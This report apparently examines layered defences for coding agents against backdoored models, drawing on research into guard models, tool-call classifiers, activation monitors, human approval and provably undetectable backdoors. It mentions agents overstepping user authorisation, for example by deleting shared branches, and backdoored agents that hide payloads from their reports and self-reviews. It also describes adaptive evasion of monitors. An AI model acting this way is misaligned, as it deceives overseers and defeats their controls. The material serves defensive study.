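The company can also add a second limit that doesn't depend on the first. Schneider points out that when several monitors run together, a program has to satisfy all of their rules. If the harness's check on network addresses failed, a firewall on another machine would still restrict the agent to the two permitted sites. The two checks should share as little code as possible, because a fault in a common library could disable both.

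## Whether monitors, guard models and human approval add assurance

Defence in depth means stacking protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, as when a company puts a firewall behind the harness's own address check. Many operators also add weaker layers, such as a second model that reviews commands or a person who approves them. These layers provide evidence rather than guarantees, but they may catch harms that no rule about actions can exclude, such as a weak line of code in a permitted edit.

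### The case for several layers

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* divides an agent's protections into four layers. The model layer covers training and refusals. The safety system filters content and logs behaviour while the agent runs. The application layer sets the agent's tools, its permissions and the points where a person must step in. The positioning layer covers what the interface tells users about the system. Microsoft argues that no layer is enough alone, because each handles failures that the others can't fully cover. It gives the application layer the most weight because that is the only layer the company building the agent fully controls. This position is close to that of people who want to enforce rules outside the model.

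Microsoft applies the same reasoning to backdoors in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It recommends securing the build, testing the model and monitoring its behaviour in use, but accepts that no complex system can rule out every risk. To defend against prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) combines detectors, which sometimes fail, with fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data.

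### When miss rates multiply

Dung and Mai (2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*) show that the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If all ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times that of a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

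For two layers, the general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last factor equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate only if the failures are independent.

Suppose the software company's model reviews each of its own commands, then writes a one-line summary for a developer, who approves or rejects the command. In tests on ordinary dangerous commands, the review misses 5% and the developer misses 10%. If these misses are independent, 0.5% of dangerous commands get through.

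Now suppose the weights carry a backdoor and the agent opens a file that contains the trigger. The model outputs the payload, approves it as the reviewer and summarises it as routine tidying. The developer sees nothing to object to, so one trigger has defeated both layers. If a fifth of all dangerous commands come from such a backdoor, the share that gets through is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 20.4%,

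about forty times the 0.5% that the company expected. Another review by the same model can't bring this below 20%.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing safe models and tentatively concluded that many of them can fail in the same ways. They advise that a mediocre safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others can be worth more than a better one that fails when they do. They didn't examine runtime monitors, but this advice applies to monitors too.

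An operator can't measure how far its safeguards overlap against an unknown backdoor, but it can work out what each control relies on.

| Controls | What they rely on |
|---|---|
| System prompts, refusals, self-reports, written reasoning, a judge on the same weights | The suspect model behaving or reporting honestly |
| Separate guard models, tool-call monitors, anomaly detectors | The harm being recognisable from the agent's actions |
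| Probes, layer fingerprints | The backdoor leaving an unusual pattern in the model's internal activity |

Human approval can belong in either of the first two rows, depending on what the person sees.

### Controls that rely on the suspect model

A system prompt is the operator's standing instruction to the model, such as "never read the release key". A clean model usually follows it, but the prompt is only input, so nothing outside the weights makes a backdoored model follow it.

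Refusals come from safety training, which can leave a backdoor in place. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models behaved normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. According to Dung and Mai's summary, the backdoor could remain even after the researchers combined training on human feedback, fine-tuning on harmless and honest examples, and training against inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

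Later work found the same persistence in agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, reinforcement learning raised a backdoored customer-service agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded completed tasks, even when the agent leaked data along the way. Backdoors don't always persist this well, and Zhan and colleagues' coding backdoors weakened much more under clean training. Researchers have also become better at detecting such backdoors, using scanners before deployment and monitors of a model's internal activity.

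An agent's reports of its own actions add very little assurance. Syros and colleagues' agent left the payload out of its final message, and a model that hides an action can also give a false answer when asked about it.

Written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, is more useful, but mainly when it is incriminating. Suppose a backdoored model mentions the trigger in half of the runs where the backdoor fires, and a clean model never writes anything similar. A mention would then show that a suspicious command is a payload, but reasoning without a mention would only halve the odds that it is. The odds would fall by less if the attacker had trained the model to write harmless explanations.

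Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing most human approvals with a classifier, itself a language model, that judges each risky tool call before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is fine. Anthropic wants it to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic also considers monitoring written reasoning a useful complement, because reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

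When that description was written, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the agent ran on the same model, they would share any backdoor. Removing the agent's prose reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because the trigger may be in the user's request. A classifier running on another developer's model would be more independent.

### Guard models in *Malice in Agentland*

A guard model is a separate model that checks an agent's inputs or actions for signs of harm. Because it has its own weights, a backdoor in the agent doesn't automatically disable it, but the guard model still has to recognise the backdoor's payload as harmful.

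*Malice in Agentland*, published in October 2025, tested this on agents that handled customer-service requests or navigated websites. The backdoor made them send private information to an attacker's server, and the researchers compromised the agents in three ways:

- They added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. In the customer-service test, 100 examples in a set of about 4,000 gave a success rate of 97.1%, while 40 had no effect.
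- They started from a base model that already had the backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean data. The backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer service and every time on the web.
- They planted instructions in web pages or tool results that a stronger "teacher" agent encountered while producing training examples. The teacher obeyed, and the agent trained on its example runs learned to do the same.

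Even before the poisoned fine-tuning, the planted instructions in the last attack sometimes worked as ordinary prompt injection. The fine-tuning raised their success rate from 17% to 100% in customer-service tasks and from 41% to 91.7% in web tasks.

Two guard models, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, then checked what the agents read and did, and ended the task if they found anything suspicious. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

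| Task and attack | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, poisoned examples | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, poisoned examples | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Customer service, poisoned environment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, poisoned environment | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

LlamaFirewall did better in one further test, cutting the success rate of a smaller agent's backdoor from 54.6% to 36.8%, but it made no difference with a larger agent on the same tasks.

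The researchers attribute this to the guards judging inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending customer data to a web address can be a normal part of an agent's job, and whether a particular call is malicious depends on the user's request and everything that has happened since. The guards also checked mostly for other things, such as jailbreaks and unethical content. A firewall with a short list of permitted addresses would have blocked these uploads without judging their purpose, unless the attacker's server was on the list.

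### Monitors that judge each tool call

Anthropic's classifier has more context because it compares each call with the user's request. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first blocked. Anthropic measured both stages on real and artificial actions.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
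| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the overeager cases, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting shared branches when asked to tidy up. The 17% miss rate rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The same mistake might let a backdoor's harmful action through if the backdoor fires when the user has requested something similar.

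The classifier did better on the data thefts, which are closer to a backdoor's payload. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, later inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), improvements after these tests reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. None of these figures comes from an agent with a backdoor in its weights.

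Other tests may be less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account, gives a miss rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous permission requests, partly because file edits didn't reach the classifier. Anthropic confirms that edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control. The classifier therefore gives the software company no protection against a security hole written into the repository, and catching one depends entirely on whoever reviews the code.

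### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector looks for unusual behaviour over a whole session. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, built one that uses 51 measurements, including how long each step took, how many files the agent read and how much data it produced. The study used 1,198 recorded sessions from six models, and half of the sessions included an attack.

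A detector trained to identify attacks in one model's sessions was right 92.7% of the time on new sessions from that model, but only 49.2% of the time on sessions from the other five models. Half of the sessions contained an attack, so 49.2% is no better than chance. Timing measurements varied most between models, although some of that variation may come from the suppliers' hardware. A majority vote among the six detectors was only 62.8% accurate, because most of them had been trained on a different model from the one that produced the session. Training a single detector on sessions from all six models, with the model's identity as an input, raised accuracy to 90.6%.

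That result is encouraging for a company that keeps its detector up to date, but it provides little evidence about backdoored weights, which Sanna excluded from the study. The attacks came from malicious examples placed in the model's context and from tools that secretly copied data. The detector was also trained on labelled examples of the same attacks it later had to find, which a company looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

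As with scans for edited weights, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Sanna gives the example of 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of which contain an attack. The detector would find about 93 of the 100 attacks and raise about 703 false alarms. Nearly 800 sessions would need investigating every day, and about 12% of them would contain an attack.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An operator that runs the model on its own machines can record these without relying on anything the model writes.

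A probe is a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in a model's activations. It is normally trained on labelled examples, so it is better suited to known attacks such as jailbreaks than to a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

*Malice in Agentland* tested a defence called Watch the Weights, which works without knowledge of the trigger. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. It measures how strongly the model's activations line up with those directions on clean tasks, and flags any task that falls outside the range those clean tasks set. The defence caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.03 (1 ÷ 0.97) in customer service, and leaves them unchanged on the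 web. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the clean tasks used to set the range, which differed too much from the agent's real work.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, report better results from a monitor that they published in April. It rests on the idea that activations change smoothly from layer to layer when a model processes ordinary text, and jump when a trigger redirects it. The monitor works like this:

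1. For each layer ℓ, take the activations h_ℓ at the end of the input and compute the change to the next layer, δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
2. Compare this with the average change μ_ℓ and its standard deviation σ_ℓ on 200 clean examples. The layer's score is s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖, which is large when the change is unusual.
3. Combine the scores of all layers into one number, allowing for the fact that neighbouring layers tend to vary together.
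4. If that number exceeds a threshold, return a safe message before the model outputs anything.

Min and colleagues tried 14 backdoors on each of four models. In two cases the monitor let through about 77% of triggered inputs. They left these cases out of their main averages because the two models also showed the backdoor's behaviour on clean inputs, so the backdoor was hardly hidden. This is a fair reason, since ordinary testing might have exposed those models, but the table gives averages with and without the two cases.

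| Model | Triggered inputs missed, all cases | Without the excluded case | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

One of the backdoors imitated those in *Sleeper Agents*. In one version on the 14-billion-parameter model, 10% of triggered inputs still got past the monitor.

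The backdoors in this study made models write negative text or refuse requests, so the results may not carry over to tool calls. False alarms would also be a serious problem for an agent. If each of 50 steps had an independent 15% chance of a false alarm, only about three sessions in 10,000 would finish without one. The company could instead run the check only before rare, consequential steps. It could first set the threshold on its own coding tasks, because Min and colleagues found that a general set of clean examples didn't work for email or questions about code.

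Some of the attackers tested knew exactly how the monitor worked and prepared for it. For one backdoor on Llama-3, this raised the share of triggered inputs that got past the monitor from zero to 76.5%, while for two others the share never exceeded 16.5% and 4.0%. Activations are hard to fake in every layer at once, but whoever made the weights had some influence over the activations, so a normal reading can't guarantee that no backdoor has been triggered.

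### What the person approving an action sees

Human approval should be an unusually independent layer because a person doesn't share the model's weights. Much of that independence is lost if the model writes the description the person reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them.

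The harness should therefore show the literal action, copied from the tool call it will execute. If the model describes the action as updating the release notes but the command uploads a credentials file, the person can at least see the mismatch. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so it may help to show the command first and the model's explanation only on request.

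The model also shouldn't decide when to ask for human approval. Microsoft recommends defining the conditions for human review in ordinary code, because review is pointless if the model can avoid it by arguing that it isn't needed. A release service that always waits for a maintainer's approval follows this recommendation.

### Approval fatigue

People often approve dangerous commands even when the literal command is on the screen. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a separate test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89%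 of the same commands.

Anthropic used this study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a well-designed payload might look much more ordinary.

By these counts, the testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the rate would have fallen to 9.5%. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

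Requesting human approval more often can make the review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that requests approval five times with one that does so hundreds of times. The second submits more actions for review, but by the three-hundredth request the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve". On this view, human attention is limited, and an operator should reserve it for the few actions that matter most.

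In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, but they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they suspect danger. A plan is also just text that the model wrote, so approving it doesn't protect the company if a backdoored model then does something else.

Reviewing finished code is harder than reviewing a command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that passed the automatic checks, or had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Participants readily identified faulty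 code when a check had visibly failed.

The defects weren't malicious, but a security hole planted by a backdoor would also be silent. The company's maintainer could easily read the changes, feel sure of them and approve a bad release. Tests that the agent can't edit would help, because each hole they detect becomes a visible failure, which people are much better at noticing. The company could then ask for one careful approval per release instead of hundreds of quick ones during the work.

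## Whether a backdoor can escape every inspection, and be disabled unfound

Every detector, scanner and reviewer described so far misses some backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that even better tools could not catch every backdoor in some kinds of model, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. An operator could still try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Chip designers worked out ways to do this more than a decade ago, and researchers are now trying to do the same for models.

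### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a backdoor, then charges applicants to change a few unimportant digits in their applications, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor because ordinary applications don't contain the change.

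Their definition involves three procedures:

- Train is the honest procedure. It takes the data and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is very close to x but gets the opposite answer from h̃.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For every such test D, the two probabilities

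Pr[D flags h̃] and Pr[D flags h]

must be almost exactly equal. Neither a flag nor a pass then gives the buyer any information.

Whether a backdoor can be found depends partly on what the tester can access. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can find it just by entering inputs and reading outputs, which is all a customer can do with a model that runs on the supplier's computers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can find it even with the complete model, including the weights.

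### A trigger that nobody can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues build a black-box undetectable backdoor from digital signatures, the same tool that developers use to sign their model files. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message m and another part as a possible signature s. It contains a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Let V(m, s) be 1 if s is a valid signature of m, and 0 if it isn't. Then

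h̃(m, s) = the attacker's answer if V(m, s) = 1, and h(m, s) otherwise.

The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If this takes about 2^128 attempts, a common design target for modern signatures, a computer that makes a billion attempts per second would need about 10^22 years. Reading the model's code doesn't help the tester find a trigger, because the code contains only the public key.

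Microsoft's scanner benefits because an approximate version of an ordinary trigger can still activate a backdoor. It loses this advantage when the trigger is a digital signature, because a nearly correct signature is still invalid. Each signature is also valid for only one message, so someone who has seen several triggered inputs still can't create a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. A complete log would still be useful, because anyone could rerun a recorded triggered input to show that the backdoor exists.

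The method works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The paper also shows how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged, so further training may not remove a backdoor.

But the method doesn't hide the part of the model that checks signatures. An inspector with the weights might recognise that part, even if they couldn't trigger the backdoor. This gives the software company a reason to prefer a model whose weights it can download to one it can only reach over the internet.

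A signature is also a less convenient trigger for attacking an agent. A developer's own request could contain the file path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger, but it would never contain a valid signature, so the attacker has to get one into something the agent reads, next to the message it signs. The company could make this harder by limiting whose text reaches the agent.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

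The white-box result covers a much simpler kind of network, which learns from random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never change, and training sets only the weights of the output layer. For an input x, the answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)),

where the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and training sets the weights wᵢ.

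The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random-number generator. The vectors it produces look random, but in essence there is a secret vector k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the whole sum and the answer change sign too.

A test that could distinguish these vectors from truly random ones could also be used to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problem being hard. If it is hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Its undetectability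 depends on the assumption that a certain faint pattern is hard to find in random data.

These hidden backdoors are easy to copy. Anyone who sees both x and x + k can subtract to find k, then add it to any other input. More importantly, developers of language models train every layer through very many small updates. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

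The result also shows that repeating a model's training won't reveal the backdoor if the checker reuses the developer's random numbers, because the second run reproduces it. The checker should therefore supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together, which works as long as at least one is honest.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to a much wider range of networks. It assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that they work as before but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets.

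The proof needs a strong form of obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. It also needs a pseudorandom generator, a program G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into one twice as long that still looks random. The attacker's model contains a long string r, and the backdoor opens for any input that contains a seed s with G(s) = r. The proof then has three steps:

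1. In the backdoored model, r = G(s*), where s* is the attacker's secret seed.
2. Replace r with a truly random string of the same length. No efficient test can notice, because G's outputs look random. But G has very few possible outputs compared with all strings of that length. With 128-bit seeds, the chance that any seed produces the new r is at most 1 in 2^128, so almost certainly no input opens the backdoor.
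3. The model now gives the same outputs as the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

If no test can detect either change, no test can tell the backdoored model from the clean one.

To backdoor a language model, the attacker packs an honest model and a malicious one into the same program, and a hidden message in the prompt switches between them. Kalavasis and colleagues give typos as an example, with a normal spelling standing for 0 and a misspelling for 1. They assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists but don't build one, and they call their constructions "purely theoretical".

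They also explain why the attacker can't simply hide a hard logic puzzle whose solution opens the backdoor. SAT, the standard puzzle of this kind, is thought to be hard only in the sense that no efficient algorithm solves every case. A backdoor needs puzzles that are hard when picked at random, and nobody has shown that SAT provides them, so the proof relies on a pseudorandom generator.

The faster SAT algorithms that appeared in 2026 don't by themselves refute the assumptions behind these proofs. They take less than exponential time, but that can still be far longer than the polynomial time allowed for an efficient test. For example, a running time of 2^√n grows more slowly than 2^n but eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. This doesn't settle how long a key must be to stay safe in practice.

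### What the proofs mean for today's models

The proofs rule out a test that works on every possible model, but they don't show that the backdoors people have actually planted in large language models are undetectable. Zeng and colleagues' detector and Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*) can often find the traces that Lazarus and poisoned data leave. Practical detection is still unreliable. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several search methods on a benchmark and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself.

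Goldwasser and colleagues consider a malicious trainer who controls the whole training process. An attacker who can only put poisoned documents on the web has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think this kind of poisoning would probably fail to meet their white-box standard, because existing statistical methods can find its traces.

White-box undetectability also depends on what honest models look like. Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoor is undetectable among obfuscated models, but an obfuscated model would stand out on today's model hubs, where developers publish ordinary weights. The software company could refuse any model whose publisher had deliberately made it unreadable. Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure.

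The theory is more worrying when a supplier offers a model only over the internet. The signature method then works without obfuscation, and the customer can't look for the part that checks signatures. Passing any number of test prompts therefore can't rule out a backdoor.

### Depriving a chip of its trigger

An undetectable backdoor still needs its trigger to activate. In 2011, the computer scientists Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed leaving any hardware trojans in place and blocking their triggers. They considered triggers based on time, data and the order of events, each of which needs its own defence.

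A time trigger counts clock ticks and fires at a set number, perhaps months after the tests. Resetting the power regularly defeats it. Suppose the buyer switches a chip on, tests it for an hour and sees nothing wrong. If the system then resets the chip every hour, the counter returns to zero each time and never goes higher than it did during the test. The system has to save the chip's work elsewhere before each reset. The defence fails if the trojan can store its count in memory that survives without power.

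A backdoor with a data trigger activates when it receives a particular value, like the 72-bit password in the Multics trap door. Scrambling the data defeats this kind of trigger. Before a value v reaches an untrusted memory chip, trusted circuitry XORs it with a secret random key k, and the chip stores v ⊕ k. When the value comes back, the circuitry XORs it with k again and recovers v, because (v ⊕ k) ⊕ k = v. If an attacker sends a 64-bit trigger, the backdoor receives a random number instead, which matches the trigger with a probability of 1 in 2^64.

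Scrambling the data is easy for memory, which only has to return what it receives. An adder has to calculate with the values, so the scrambling must leave the answer recoverable. For example, trusted circuitry could hide a and b from the adder by sending it a + r and b + s, where r and s are random, and then subtracting r + s from the result.

A sequence trigger activates when ordinary events occur in an unusual order, such as a certain pattern of reads and writes. Scrambling the data doesn't help, because the chip must still receive usable read and write commands. The system can instead shuffle events whose order doesn't matter and insert dummy events among those whose order does. If a trojan needs ten different events in one exact order, a random shuffle has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of producing it. An attacker could keep trying, so the defence works much better against long sequences. Short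 ones are more likely to occur by accident during testing, which would expose the trojan.

Suppressing triggers has no effect on a trojan that doesn't need one, such as Becker and colleagues' weakened random-number generator. The circuits that reset, scramble and reorder are also part of the trusted computing base, so they need protection from the same attackers.

### Adding noise to a model's input

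An operator can also try to scramble a model's input by adding random noise. In the method that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, the operator runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and averages the answers. Suppose the input is a single number x, every answer lies between −1 and 1, and the average covers all inputs within a distance σ of x. If the trigger moves the input by a distance d, the averages with and without the trigger cover almost the same inputs, so they differ by at most d/σ. With σ = 100 and d = 1, the trigger changes the average by at most 0.01.

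This guarantee holds however the attacker chose the weights. But the operator has to know how far a trigger can move the input and choose σ to be much larger than that distance. An attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that moves the input further, or build redundancy into the signature so that it survives the noise. The operator can't keep raising σ, because more noise also blurs the answers to clean inputs and eventually makes the model useless.

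Averaging also doesn't make the answers correct. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax office whose fraud detector secretly approves everybody on the attacker's list. The attacker can make the detector approve every filing close to a listed person's, so the average over noisy copies of that person's filing is wrong too. The detector's overall accuracy would hardly change, because these filings are a small share of the total.

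The method is harder to apply to text, because no small random change to a shell command reliably preserves its meaning. The company could correct the spelling in documents before the agent reads them. This would probably destroy a trigger made of deliberate typos, but it wouldn't remove a correctly spelled file path used as a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper compares removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u and calculate

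(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. The u's cancel, so the result is x + y if P gets all three right. If the errors are independent, at least one goes wrong about 39% of the time. Repeating the calculation with 101 different values of u and taking the most common answer brings the chance of error below about 1%. This is much like hiding numbers from an untrusted adder, except that here the untrusted program also does the scrambling.

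Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line (linear) function of the inputs. To get the answer for an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, the operator does the following:

1. Pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each looks like an ordinary input when taken separately.
2. Run the suspect model on these two inputs, but never on x* itself.
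3. Extend the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at x*.
4. Repeat with new pairs and take the median, so that a few wrong answers don't matter.

Because the model never receives x*, a trigger in x* has no effect. The attacker could corrupt every input near x*, but the random inputs are usually far away. The method also needs no new training data, and the number of times it runs the model doesn't increase with the number of values in each input. Training a new linear model would take more examples as that number grew.

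This method reduces accuracy, because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, to get an answer within 1 unit for inputs of 1,000 numbers, the operator needs a model that is normally accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit. An improved version magnifies errors less, as long as the errors in the real-world data are harmless noise.

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method for cleaning an entire model, which works when a few simple patterns largely determine the correct answers, as in a small decision tree. The operator uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength again with trustworthy data. The result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

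These methods assume nothing about the suspect model except that it is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the buyer can test. But they require the task's correct answers to follow a simple mathematical form, which is a strong assumption. Some prediction tasks come close. Nobody knows of such a form for the correct next command in a coding session, so the proofs don't help the company's agent.

Other researchers have given up the guarantee and tried to weaken backdoors in language models directly. A Russian news article by Antipov (2026), *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), describes three such methods:

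- For a model that somebody has fine-tuned by adding a small set of extra weights, researchers identify the directions in those weights that carry the backdoor's influence and remove them. This cut the success rate of attacks from almost 100% to below 10%, without retraining.
- During fine-tuning, researchers steer any malicious behaviour into a separate block of the network, which they then switch off by setting one number to zero. In most tests, on four families of models, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
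- When nobody knows the trigger or has a clean copy, researchers plant different backdoors of their own in several copies of the suspect model. They look for components that these backdoors have in common, suppress them, and repair the damage with a little ordinary training.

The separate block helps a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't trust, but not one that downloads a model with a backdoor already in it. Planting test backdoors suits the software company best because it needs little information. It works only if the attacker's backdoor uses the same components as the researchers' test backdoors, and an attacker who knows the method could try to avoid those components. The remaining success rate of up to 10% is also not much better than what ordinary clean fine-tuning achieves. Clean fine-tuning had already brought two of Zhan and colleagues' plain backdoors down to a similar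 level, though the attacks were different.

### Steering sixteen backdoored models

Removal changes the weights, but an operator can also intervene while the model runs. In activation steering, the operator adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations h in one of the model's layers:

h → h + αv.

The direction v is supposed to represent a concept or behaviour, and α sets how strongly to push along it. If some direction represented "the backdoor is active", pushing the opposite way might disable the backdoor.

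On 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were worried about "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and people have downloaded some of them millions of times. Because abliteration itself changes the weights, a buyer who compares an abliterated model with the original can't easily tell whether somebody also added a backdoor.

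The researchers found a steering direction using six questions from earlier work at Anthropic, which had shown that simple probes can detect when some backdoored models are about to misbehave. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but as Harabor and colleagues point out, a real user wouldn't know the trigger. A user who did could filter it out of the input.

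They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A coding agent's output is all written, so the company would have to test a steered model on complete coding tasks.

A direction that helps to detect a backdoor may be useless for disabling it. Detection only requires that the activations differ when the backdoor is active, and changing the activations along that direction can have quite different effects. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they may not be typical. Still, an operator who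 tests a small change along a direction can't assume that a larger one will have a stronger version of the same effect.

### Why ordinary triggers are hard to scramble

Zeng and colleagues describe a Lazarus backdoor that fires when the date 2027-01-01 appears in the agent's terminal, and another that fires on the name of a software project. Such triggers are harder to suppress than a secret number in a memory chip, because the memory returns a value without using it, while an agent often needs to use a date or a name to do its job.

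Let x be the original input, S(x) the scrambled input and T(x) the information the task requires. The model can do the task only if it can work out T(x) from S(x). If the trigger depends only on T(x), a backdoored model that can do the task can also detect the trigger in S(x). Any scrambling that removes such a trigger therefore removes information the task needs.

The company can still hide information that its agent doesn't need. If the agent only has to pass a host name from one command to another, the harness can show the model a placeholder such as HOST_1 and restore the real name before it executes the call. But if the agent has to decide whether a server is a test machine or one that customers use, it may need the name itself, or a label that reveals the same thing.

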